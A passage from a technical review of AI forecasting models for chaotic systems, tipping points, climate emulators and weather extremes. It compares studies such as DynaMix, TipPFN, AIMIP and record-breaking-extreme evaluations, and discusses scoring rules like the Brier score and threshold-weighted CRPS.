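Given 2,000 points of context from each of 54 new chaotic systems, DynaMix reproduced the attractors and power spectra over 10,000-step rollouts significantly better than Chronos, Chronos-2, Panda, TimesFM and other pretrained models. Its ten-step forecasts were about as good as those of the best competitors. Hemmer and Durstewitz suggest that the other models fail because most treat each variable separately, they learn only short-term prediction, and they tend to copy from the context.

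Zhang and Gilpin found that copying beat DynaMix on both short-term error and distance between attractors. Their test may have disadvantaged DynaMix by presenting one variable at a time, because DynaMix uses the relationships between variables. On the long rollouts, DynaMix's Lyapunov exponents correlated better with the true values than copying's did (0.47 compared with 0.34), but its fractal dimensions correlated worse (0.52 compared with 0.72).

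Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, explain how copying and chaos are related. They reduced DynaMix to a formula with two parameters, or one if the formula has to reproduce the context exactly:

z′ = c′ + α(z − c).

Here z is the current state, c is the nearest state in the context, and c′ is the state that followed c. With α = 0, the formula copies c′, and the paper proves that every rollout then ends in a repeating cycle. With α above 1, the rollout can be chaotic, because the gap between z and the recorded path grows a little at each step until a different recorded state is nearest and the rollout follows the path from that state instead.

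The training objective determines which of these happens. Minimising the one-step error gave α below 1 on most of the 54 test systems, so the rollouts settled into cycles or fixed points. Choosing the parameters to match the attractor gave a typical α of about 1.01. The largest Lyapunov exponents then correlated with the true ones at about 0.90, compared with 0.18 after one-step training. However, one-step training gave more accurate forecasts over intermediate horizons. A developer may therefore have to choose between the two parts of fidelity, at least in a model this small.

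The formula also stretches differences equally in every direction between switches, whereas the Lorenz system shrinks them very fast in one direction. The formula can therefore match the system's largest Lyapunov exponent without matching the full spectrum of exponents.

A different approach is to train a larger network on many more systems. *ChaosNexus* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained one on about 20,000 synthetic chaotic systems, with a loss that penalises both squared error and differences in the distribution of states, and tested it on about 9,300 new systems. Lower values are better in every column.

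| Model | sMAPE over 128 steps | Distance between attractors | Error in fractal dimension | Error in largest Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNexus | 68.9 | 1.2 | 0.203 | 0.065 |
| Panda | 69.6 | 2.4 | 0.227 | 0.067 |
| Chronos (large), retrained on chaotic systems | 69.8 | 2.7 | 0.210 | 0.069 |
| DynaMix | 70.4 | 6.9 | 0.145 | 0.067 |
| Chronos (large) | 82.7 | 11.7 | 0.219 | 0.072 |
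| Copying | 92.1 | 6.1 | 0.106 | 0.065 |

Copying is no longer the best short-term method here, and retraining on chaotic systems removed most of Chronos's disadvantage. That is good evidence that the training data matter. But the top four models are too close in short-term error to rank, and copying still has the smallest error in fractal dimension. The test systems also came from the same collection as the systems used to train ChaosNexus and Panda, which probably helped those two models.

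ChaosNexus also predicted temperatures at weather stations around the world with an average error below 1 °C over five days, without any training on weather. The other data-driven forecasters in the comparison had errors of at least 3 °C, but most of them were trained on at most 0.5% of the available weather records. A comparison with an ordinary weather forecast would be more informative.

All these models get a fairly long context. *PhyxMamba* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests a context of only one Lyapunov time, or 30 points. On the Lorenz system, its model had an sMAPE of 3.3 over the next Lyapunov time, compared with 92 for Chronos-2, 106 for Panda, 110 for DynaMix and 113 for copying.

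This gap is little evidence of which design is better, because PhyxMamba had trained on about 1,000 Lyapunov times of the same system and the others had never seen it. N-BEATS, a general forecasting network that received the same training, scored 5.3. The zero-shot methods need a much longer context from an unfamiliar chaotic system, because one this short contains almost nothing to copy and little to infer the rules from. The gap was much smaller on records of the El Niño climate cycle, where PhyxMamba scored 40.2 and copying scored 44.7.

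Neither the ChaosNexus comparison nor the PhyxMamba comparison is a strong test of long-run statistics. Their rollouts lasted 512 and 300 steps respectively, well short of the usual minimum of 1,000.

### The butterfly effect in AI weather models

Weather is the most important practical case. AI weather models such as Pangu-Weather train on about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere, typically 6 to 24 hours ahead. They match or beat the best physics-based models on many accuracy scores.

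However, they seem to lack the *butterfly effect* in its strict sense, which is stronger than ordinary chaos. In ordinary chaos, a forecaster can always gain more time by reducing the initial error, as the horizon formula shows. In the atmosphere, smaller disturbances grow faster, so each reduction gains less time, and the forecast can't be extended past a fixed limit. Suppose errors take four days to spread from weather patterns 500 km across to patterns 1,000 km across, two days from 250 to 500 km, one day from 125 to 250 km, and so on. The total is 4 + 2 + 1 + …, which never exceeds eight days, however small the first disturbance was.

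To test for this effect, researchers start a group of forecasts from almost identical states, measure how fast their winds diverge, and repeat the test with smaller and smaller initial differences. In physics-based models, the smallest differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that differences in an AI model grew slowly, and at the same rate whatever their size. They later found the same in AI models of very different designs.

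Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues traced the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes (*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, August 2026). They used a version of another Lorenz system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks that learned only from the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks of the same design that learned from all the variables at every time step showed something like it, but their forecasts of the slow variables had about seven times the error.

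In the networks trained on the reduced data, the Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables was about one-eighth of its true value. Small errors in these variables therefore grow more slowly in the networks than in the real system. This doesn't mean that the networks' forecasts stay accurate eight times as long, because the real system still amplifies the disturbances that the networks leave out.

The experiment also counts against two other explanations. One is that minimising squared error blurs the forecasts, but these networks all minimised squared error, and some of them showed rapid growth. The other is that the problem comes from the way weather agencies reconstruct past weather, by merging observations with a physics model. But rapid growth was also missing from AI models trained only on simulated weather, which involves no such merging.

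Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the past. A network trained on real weather was skilful 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Predicting the past should be nearly impossible, because friction and mixing erase information, and small errors grow rapidly when the equations are run backwards. The network had evidently learned a system that was smoother and more reversible than the atmosphere.

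Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, an established model, which predict 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours ahead. The 24-hour version stayed skilful for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. With the 1-hour version, small differences grew rapidly, but skill lasted only 2.0 days. Part of that loss may come from errors compounding, since the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover a day. It also produced more small-scale variation than the real data contain, so the rapid growth may be partly an artefact. The researchers don't claim that this growth is the true butterfly effect.

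They argue that the missing effect can be a feature or a defect. It helps in forecasting large weather patterns several days ahead, because the network learns the average influence of small processes without having to represent them, and so avoids their rapid error growth. Weather modellers have long made a similar choice by removing sound waves, which hardly affect the weather, from their equations. Small-scale processes affect the weather a great deal, however, so the missing effect may be a defect in long climate simulations and in forecasts several weeks ahead, which rely on realistic differences between runs to estimate uncertainty. It might also contribute to errors on unprecedented extremes, which are discussed under rare events.

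The defect may matter little for today's forecasts, because AI and physics-based models behave similarly when the initial differences are large. It would matter more to a weather agency that used an AI model to decide whether to buy better instruments. Each thousandfold reduction in the initial error would add the same number of days to the forecast in the AI model, but fewer days each time in the real atmosphere.

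## Tipping points

A chaotic system keeps the same attractor even when forecasts of it go wrong, but some systems lose their attractor. This loss often depends on a *control parameter*, a fixed or slowly changing quantity such as the load on a power grid. A *bifurcation* is a change in the kind of behaviour a system shows as its control parameter passes some value, such as a change from a steady state to an oscillation. A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which the system moves abruptly to a different kind of behaviour, and it may not move back when the old conditions return. People often want a world model to predict how a system will behave beyond a tipping point, even though all their data come from before it.

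### How a stable state disappears

The equation dx/dt = r + x − x³ is a simple example, with x as the state and r as the control parameter. At r = 0, the system can rest at x = −1 or x = 1, with an unstable equilibrium between them at x = 0. The system moves to −1 if it starts below 0 and to 1 if it starts above 0. Suppose the system rests in the lower state and r slowly rises.

| r | Lower stable state | Unstable state | Time for a small disturbance to shrink by a factor of 2.7 |
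|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.2 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 5.3 |
| 0.40 | none | none | |

At r = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, the lower stable state meets the unstable state at x = −0.58 and both vanish. The system then moves to the upper state, near x = 1.15. Lowering r to 0.38 doesn't return it to the lower state, because the upper state is still stable there. It returns only once r falls below −0.385.

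Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, distinguish three causes of tipping:

- *Bifurcation.* The control parameter crosses the threshold, as above.
- *Noise.* A random push carries the system past the unstable state. This takes a push of 1 at r = 0 but only 0.45 at r = 0.30.
- *Rate.* Conditions change too fast for the system to follow. Suppose r stays at 0, but both stable states and the balance point between them slide downwards together at speed c. The system lags behind the lower state. Its position y, measured from the moving balance point, follows dy/dt = c + y − y³, which is the same equation with c in place of r. The system therefore keeps up at speeds below 0.385. At higher speeds the balance point overtakes it, even though a stable lower state exists at every moment.

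### What data from one side leave open

Suppose someone records this system, with little noise, at values of r up to 0.30. The state stays between −1 and −0.79. Any rule that agrees with r + x − x³ in that range fits the recordings, whatever it does elsewhere. One such rule might have an upper state at 1.15, another at 50, and a third none. The modeller can predict what happens past the threshold from these recordings only by also assuming something about the form of the rule, for example that it is a cubic. More noise or varied starting points help, because they take the system further from its resting state.

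The timing is also hard to predict. At r = 0.40, the system takes about 19 time units to get from −1 to 1 and spends most of that time near where the lower state used to be, so a system can still look normal just after it crosses a threshold.

Warning that a transition is near is a more modest goal than simulating what happens after it, because signs that the present state is weakening are enough for a warning. To simulate what follows, a model must also capture the rules that govern states the system has not yet visited.

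### Warning that a transition is near

The last column of the table shows why the classical warning signs appear. As the lower state weakens, disturbances take longer to fade, which is called *critical slowing down*. Under continual small random shocks, the system's variance is about ten times as large at r = 0.38 as at r = 0, and the correlation between values one time unit apart rises from 0.14 to 0.83. Researchers look for both trends in real records, but these trends are clear only in long records of slowly changing systems, and tipping caused by noise or rapid change can happen without them.

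Sevinchan and colleagues trained a transformer, TipPFN, to recognise a wider range of signs. They used only synthetic data, from about 120,000 systems. In each one, a two-variable subsystem approaches one of three standard bifurcations and drives up to 14 other variables that interact at random. TipPFN estimates the remaining distance to the threshold, on a scale from 1 (far away) to 0 (at the threshold). It can do this from a short record alone or with up to three earlier runs of the same system as examples.

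The scores below give the probability that a method assigns a higher risk to a run heading for a transition than to one that isn't. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Test | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples | Rising variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New runs of a training type (the kind of threshold in the equation above) | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Simple model of Atlantic circulation, slow change | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
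| The same, rapid change | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Epileptic seizures in patients | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Extinction of water fleas | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Noisy laboratory system | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Average of all 15 tests | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

With two examples, TipPFN has a clear lead on average. However, the examples can include a run in which the same system tipped, and nobody has a recording like that for the real Atlantic circulation. The variance method gets no examples, so the fairer comparison is with the first column, where TipPFN gets none either and its lead is much smaller. Without examples, TipPFN did worse than chance when the circulation model changed rapidly, rating the dangerous runs as safer. This is understandable, because it had trained only on bifurcations. With examples it did well on the same test, so what it had learned can transfer to another cause of tipping.

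TipPFN also signalled instability two minutes before a real power failure became apparent. This is promising, but a single blackout doesn't show how often TipPFN would raise false alarms on a healthy grid. Even a perfect warning of this kind would not describe the state that follows.

A threshold is easier to locate with data from both sides of it. Göbel and Cheng (2026), in *Bifurcations from Weight Space*, fine-tuned a small forecasting network at each of 800 parameter values of the Lorenz system. They then trained a second network to generate the forecaster's weights from the parameter, looked for the value at which the weights change fastest, and found it at 24.51 ± 0.23. The system's two resting states lose their stability at 24.74, and a chaotic attractor already exists slightly below that value.

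Forecasts outside the trained range were much less dependable. For the Rössler system, a simple oscillator that can become chaotic, the generated networks stayed accurate for 43 time units at parameter values where its cycle keeps shrinking, almost as long as the 47 inside the range. For the Lorenz system at low parameter values, where it comes to rest, they stayed accurate for 3.6 time units, compared with 20 inside the range. A rival method that reuses the forecaster from the edge of the trained range did worse on the Rössler system, at 7 time units, but better on the Lorenz system, at 15.5.

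### Simulating a collapse from safe data

In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, Zhai, Grebogi and Lai tested whether networks can simulate a collapse after training only on data in which none occurs. In their food-chain model, a resource, its consumers and their predators fluctuate chaotically until the environment's carrying capacity K passes 0.99976. Above this value, the fluctuations continue for a while and then the predators die out. The researchers trained the networks on long recordings at K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, with K as an extra input, and then had them continue a new starting sequence at K = 1.

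The study compared reservoir computers with transformers. A *reservoir computer* is a fixed random network with feedback, and training adjusts only the layer that reads out the prediction. The reservoir computers had about a thousand trainable parameters. The transformers had about five million and trained on at least a hundred times as much data. Both designs forecast the safe regimes well for four or five Lyapunov times, though the reservoir computers were more accurate.

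For each system, the researchers trained 50 models of each design and ran every model from 20 starting sequences. In each run, they raised the control parameter step by step and recorded whether the model predicted a collapse and, if so, at what value of the parameter.

| System | True threshold | Reservoir: share predicting collapse | Reservoir: average threshold | Transformer: share predicting collapse | Transformer: average threshold |
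|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 0.99976 | 1.00 | 0.99986 | 0.38 | 1.150 |
| Power grid | 2.98983 | 1.00 | 2.98983 | 0.001 | 3.026 |
| Laser pulse (Ikeda map) | 1.0027 | 1.00 | 1.0073 | 0 | none |
| Flame front (Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation) | 200.04 | 0.94 | 200.16 | 0.30 | 200.33 |

The paper also says that the transformers never predicted a single collapse. This seems to contradict the 0.38, but the two appear to describe different tests. The statement comes after a description of runs just past the threshold, such as K = 1, where the transformers kept oscillating. The 0.38 counts a collapse anywhere in the search, which covered a wider range for transformers than for reservoir computers. In the food chain, the true threshold is about 0.01 beyond the last training value, and the transformers that predicted a collapse placed it 0.16 beyond. Both these transformers and those that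 never predicted a collapse would therefore have wrongly predicted that the food chain survives at K = 1.

Neither training the transformers on 27 values of K instead of three nor changing their size stopped them from oscillating past the threshold.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference between reservoir computers and transformers to their designs. A reservoir computer has an internal state that evolves by its own rule, and a small change in the control parameter shifts that evolution smoothly. When the real attractor breaks up, the network's copy tends to break up too. A transformer computes the next value from a limited window of past values. It may learn that the parameter slightly changes the size or speed of the oscillations without learning that it can also end them.

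The researchers call this account heuristic, and no experiment in the paper isolates the proposed cause. A transformer that runs on its own output is also a dynamical system, whose state is its window of recent values, so it could in principle collapse too. The comparison also favoured the reservoir computers, because the researchers tuned the reservoir settings, including how strongly the parameter acts on the network, separately for each system but used the same transformer settings for the three smaller systems. The results are good evidence that accurate forecasts in the safe range don't guarantee a correct threshold, but weaker evidence that transformers as a class can't find one.

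The reservoir computers succeeded only in predicting that a collapse would come, and different trained networks predicted different times for it. Zhai and colleagues accept that no method can predict exactly when a collapse will happen, or what state will follow, from data that contain no collapse.

### How the control parameter enters the model

Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, trace such failures to the way the control parameter enters the model. They study networks that learn a whole family of related systems. The family shares two sets of weights, θ_c and θ_v, and each system has a learned number l, which tends to follow the control parameter. The weights for one system are then

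θ = θ_c + l · θ_v.

This formula fits real systems badly in three ways.

- *Too many effects.* A real control parameter usually acts through one or two terms of the equations, but l can change every weight in the network. Data from a narrow range hardly constrain the unnecessary changes. Their effect grows in proportion to the distance from that range, until it creates a false threshold or hides a real one. The remedy is a training penalty that pushes most of θ_v towards zero.
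- *One number for two jobs.* In real systems, a resting state can move at one rate while the speed at which disturbances fade changes at another. A single l ties the two together. The remedy, *feature splitting*, uses one number for the weights that only shift the system and another for the rest.
- *Steps in time.* Suppose x decays according to dx/dt = −px. Over a step of length Δt, it shrinks by a factor of e^(−pΔt). A model that depends on p along a straight line, fitted where p is small, uses 1 − pΔt instead. At pΔt = 0.1, the two factors are 0.905 and 0.9. At pΔt = 3 they are 0.05 and −2, so the model predicts ever larger swings in a system that really comes to rest. The paper offers no cure for this, only a formula for how far a model can extrapolate before the error exceeds a chosen tolerance. Neural ODEs, which learn rates of change, avoid the problem.

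In the first test, models were trained on the Lorenz system at 16 parameter values from 5 to 22.5, where the system always comes to rest. Models with the penalty on θ_v reproduced the chaotic attractor at 29, while models without it broke down near the transition. The second test used the Selkov model, which describes oscillations in how cells break down sugar. After training only on resting states, models with feature splitting predicted both the start of the oscillations and their end at a more distant parameter value. Giving ordinary models a second number without splitting the weights did not have this effect.

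The recurrent networks and neural ODEs that failed here have an evolving internal state, which makes it less likely that the transformers failed simply because they lack one. Trede and colleagues did not try their remedies on transformers, so it is unknown whether the remedies would have worked in the food chain.

The two systems needed different remedies. Feature splitting accounted for most of the improvement on the Selkov model but was not enough on its own for the Lorenz system. A developer with a new system could apply both remedies but would have no data from beyond the threshold to check the result.

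The training data were also unusually informative. The runs started from widely scattered states and included the period before the system settled into its resting state, so they covered much of the region where the new behaviour later appears. Recordings of a real power grid or ecosystem mostly cover states close to normal operation.

| Method | What it predicts | What it needs | What it assumes |
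|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir computer | whether a collapse follows | the full state and the exact control parameter | the trend across a few safe values continues past the threshold |
| Trede and colleagues' models | the behaviour beyond the threshold | runs at about 15 parameter values, from varied starting points | the parameter acts through few terms and in a simple form |
| TipPFN | how near the threshold is | a recent record, preferably with earlier runs | the approach resembles its synthetic examples |

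Trede and colleagues train their network without the true control parameters, and the network finds l by itself. To extrapolate, however, they fit a curve relating l to the known parameter values and read off l for the new one. A user would need those values or some other way of choosing l, although Trede and colleagues write that their method works without explicit knowledge of the true parameters.

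### Climate emulators in a warmer world

Climate emulators are AI models that simulate decades of weather with a fraction of the computation that physics-based models need. Many learn from the historical record, but users also want to know about climates warmer than any in it. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight emulators under common rules. They learned from reconstructed weather, nearly all using the years 1979 to 2014, and received sea-surface temperatures and sea ice as inputs. Carbon dioxide levels were left out because they rise so steadily that a network can use them to infer the date and memorise when particular events happened.

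In simulations of the historical climate, most of the emulators had smaller average errors than the physics-based model they were compared with, although some underestimated the recent warming. The researchers then raised all sea-surface temperatures by 2 °C and by 4 °C. There are no observations of such a climate, but physics-based models consistently predict more warming over land than over the ocean. NeuralGCM and DLESyM reproduced this pattern fairly closely. The two ArchesWeather models simulated warming but not the extra warming over land, and the other three (ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle and MD-1.5) simulated cooling over land.

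The cooling over land may be partly due to how each model fills in "sea-surface temperature" there, where none exists. Some models use a constant that stayed the same in the warmer runs. But ACE2.1-ERA5 doesn't do this and still cooled the land, so the filling method can't be the whole explanation.

Tests on the recent past gave little warning of these failures. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, measured how much five of the emulators disagreed about land temperature. The variance between models was 0.73 K² in the training years and 0.69 K² in the test years from 2015 to 2024, but about doubled to 1.42 K² with 2 °C of ocean warming. Even that is less than the 2.18 K² among five physics-based models simulating the historical climate. The emulators all learned from the same reconstruction, so their agreement is weak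 evidence that they are right. The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) calls the historical period a necessary but insufficient test.

Better training may fix some of this. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) notes that an earlier version of ACE, which did receive carbon dioxide levels, reproduced the historical warming. Physics-based models reproduce it from ocean temperatures alone, so carbon dioxide levels aren't strictly needed. The paper hides some variables during training so that the network can't rely on any single one. Doing this and removing global averages from the data together improved results on climates outside the training data.

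Researchers can also test an emulator on a past climate. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) ran an ocean emulator under the conditions of 6,000 years ago and compared it with a physics-based simulation. The emulator captured the large-scale patterns and the seasons but reproduced interactions deep in the ocean poorly. Further training that reduced its mean squared error did not always improve its results on the ancient climate. This test is easier than one with 2 °C of warming, because the ancient climate differs mainly in its patterns and requires few values far outside the training data.

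None of these experiments crosses a known tipping point. AIMIP couldn't show a collapse of the Atlantic circulation even if its emulators were perfect, because the experiment supplies the ocean temperatures in advance.

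## Rare and record-breaking events

Some events are missing from the training data simply because they are rare, even in a system far from any tipping point. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at every step. A log of 10,000 independent steps will contain no example of it 37% of the time, since 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37. Now suppose a model puts the probability at 1 in a million, a hundred times too low. The model's KL error is

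0.0001 · ln(0.0001/0.000001) + 0.9999 · ln(0.9999/0.999999) ≈ 0.00036 nats per step

A nat is the unit of information when the logarithm is natural. A model that gave a fair coin a 51.3% chance of heads would lose as much as the model with the wrong probability for the rare event. Training therefore does little to favor correcting the rare event before the coin. If the test log doesn't contain the event, the wrong model scores slightly better than one with the true probability.

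The error matters more in use. A fleet of 1,000 robots taking 10,000 steps a day each would meet the event about 1,000 times a day, while the model predicts ten. Estimating the probability to within about 20% takes roughly 25 occurrences, or 250,000 steps. (The theorem about competent agents has a similar gap, since its guarantee is weakest for rare transitions.)

### Scoring forecasts of extremes

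It seems natural to test a model on extremes by collecting the cases where an extreme occurred and measuring the error on those. This rewards exaggeration. Suppose the record for a city is 40 °C, and on days with a certain weather pattern the temperature reaches 42 °C one time in ten and 36 °C otherwise. Three forecasters see only the pattern:

| Forecast | Squared error, record days only | Squared error, all days | Brier score | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
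|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 36.6 °C, the average | 29.2 | 3.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| always 42 °C | 0 | 32.4 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 10% chance of 42 °C, 90% of 36 °C | 29.2 (for its average) | 3.2 (for its average) | 0.09 | 0.18 |

If forecasts are tested only on days when a record occurs, a forecaster who always predicts a record gets a perfect score, even though the forecasts are useless in practice. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. On those days, even a perfect forecast of the average will be lower than the records that occur, and the gap grows as the tester raises the threshold for what counts as extreme.

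The last two columns avoid the problem because they count every day. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability of passing the threshold and what happened (1 or 0). The *threshold-weighted CRPS* (continuous ranked probability score) also covers how far past the threshold the value goes:

∫ₜ^∞ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz,

where t is the threshold, F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, x is the outcome, and the bracket 1(·) is 1 if true and 0 if false. Both scores are *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Lower is better.

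A proper score can still be insensitive to errors in forecasting rare events. For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected Brier score of a forecaster who always gives a probability of zero is only 0.01% worse than that of one who knows the true probability. Testers therefore also check *tail calibration*, which means whether extremes occur as often as the forecasts imply and whether their sizes match the forecast distribution.

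### Seldom, elsewhere or never

The training data may contain a few examples of a rare event, examples only from other places, or none. Weather forecasting offers tests of each case.

Typhoons that suddenly change direction are rare in the training data of AI weather models. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared Pangu-Weather with the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Pangu's position errors were 13.5% smaller than the ECMWF model's on 83 ordinary typhoons, but 9.4% larger on 14 that turned suddenly. Rarity alone can't explain this, because Pangu's errors were 32.9% smaller on seven typhoons that looped back on themselves, which were even rarer. Xu and colleagues suspect that sudden turns depend on the fine structure of the storm's core, which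 the AI model reproduces poorly.

Researchers can test how a model handles unprecedented events by removing similar events from its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet with and without data on strong cyclones (Category 3 to 5), then tested them on Category 5 storms. All versions were about equally good at forecasting ordinary weather. The version trained without any strong cyclones couldn't forecast the Category 5 storms accurately, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones. Versions trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean basin could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because they had learned from strong cyclones in other basins.

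The same group then studied the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024, which was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. According to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), the AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead. The researchers attribute this to similar events from other regions in the training data, an effect they call *translocation*. The explanation fits the cyclone experiment, but a direct test would be to train the models without those events and see whether the forecast fails.

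A local record is a weak test of extrapolation for a model trained on global data. A temperature that is unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so the training data may already include it.

### The dispute over records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) was the first global comparison of AI and physics-based forecasts of local weather records. The researchers took the highest and lowest values at each place from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. They then compared forecasts of later heat, cold and wind records by GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with those by HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors were larger for records broken by wider margins. Sebastian Engelke,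 one of the researchers, told Carbon Brief that AI models are "relatively constrained to the range of this dataset".

All three AI models were deterministic, so each gave one forecast rather than a range. Training them to minimise squared or absolute error pushes that forecast towards the middle of the possible outcomes, as with the forecaster who always predicts 36.6 °C. HRES simulates one possible future, so it sometimes predicts a record.

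In October, Zhongwei Zhang, who had led the study, was among the researchers who tested how much this matters. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, gave four models the same cases from 2022 and changed only the score. HRES generally did best when they counted only the records that occurred. When they used a squared error that covers all cases but focuses on values beyond the record, HRES did worse than every AI model at longer lead times. Their counts of hits and errors show why. Here they are for heat, rescaled to 100 records that occurred:

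| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES catches 26 more records than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms. If only these two kinds of error matter, a city should prefer HRES when a missed record does it more harm than about 3.3 false alarms. Neither score is based on how much harm each error does. Counting only observed records leaves out false alarms, while the squared error over all cases penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss and favours models trained on squared error.

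Biegert and colleagues also assessed separately how well each forecast distinguishes likely records from unlikely ones and whether its values are right on average. All four models were similar on the first measure. Most of the differences came from the second, which a forecaster can partly correct afterwards. An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), applied the same kind of correction to every model and found GraphCast and FuXi more informative than HRES in most settings. However, it fitted the correction to the same cases it scored, so the gain may be smaller on future weather.

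### Forecasts with probabilities

Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble, a set of different possible futures. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares Google's GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble on record heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, GenCast's Brier score for records was 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherNext 2's was 24% better. A standard statistical correction improved the physics-based ensemble's score by 14%, closing more than half of its gap with each AI model.

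The AI ensembles were also well calibrated. Heat records occurred 0.94 to 0.97 times as often as the AI forecasts implied, compared with 1.48 times for the raw physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of observed records were hotter than every member of the raw physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. This last comparison includes only records that occurred, so it has the weakness described above. The corrected physics-based ensemble did just as well on it (9% to 16%), even though it predicted about 40% too many records.

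Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, including values well past the old record. Two days ahead, the AI models' threshold-weighted CRPS for heat was 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble's with the threshold at the old record, and 55% to 62% better with the threshold two local standard deviations beyond it. These results don't prove that AI models extrapolate well, because only 28 observations, each one grid cell at one time, were that far beyond the record, and some may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also predicted such heat eight times too often, so much of the AI models' advantage came from avoiding false alarms. On the 28 observations, WeatherNext 2's full forecast distribution was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's.

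The cold results are better evidence of skill at real extremes. WeatherNext 2's average tail error on the 203 observations at the same depth was about half that of the physics-based ensemble. The wind results were mixed, and a small version of GenCast was worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout.

With strong cyclones, too, AI weather models predict some properties better than others. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested GenCast, Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 and FGN (the design behind WeatherNext 2) on 178 storms. FGN gave the true position a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 with enough usable tracks, and GenCast did so for 78%. Both predicted peak winds that were too weak, but their storms had a realistic structure. The rank correlations between wind and central pressure were −0.83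 and −0.84, close to the −0.88 in the reference data.

These results don't contradict the cyclone experiment of 2025, because these models had seen strong cyclones in training. Chalumeau and colleagues chose storms that they knew had formed, so the test can't show how often the models predict a cyclone that never forms.

### What explains the disagreement

For heat and cold, the scoring method and the type of forecast explain most of the difference in results. Biegert and colleagues reversed the ranking by changing only the score, and the ensembles did well when the test evaluated probabilities instead of single values.

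Differences in the reference data explain some of the rest. Nobody measures the temperature everywhere, so researchers compare forecasts with a gridded estimate, usually either ERA5 or the starting conditions of ECMWF's own forecasts. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's starting conditions, but only 317,268 appeared in both. A model also tends to score best against the data it learned from or starts from. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored the same deterministic forecasts of the same record events in 2020 against both datasets. On heat and cold records, the AI models were more accurate than HRES when scored against ERA5, and HRES was more accurate when scored against ECMWF's starting conditions.

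Weather stations offer a partly independent check. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. This supports the claim for AI ensembles, though the margin at 72 hours is smaller than in the gridded data. The World Meteorological Organization's comparison project, described in *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), now archives reference data from five weather centres so that no model has to be judged only against its own centre's estimate. Its main set has 122 forecasts per model, all for 2024, which is a small sample for studying records.

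The evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion is strongest for wind. HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used, although this comparison again leaves out false alarms. The weak cyclone winds also support the conclusion. One likely cause is that the training data, ERA5, also underestimates the peak winds of cyclones.

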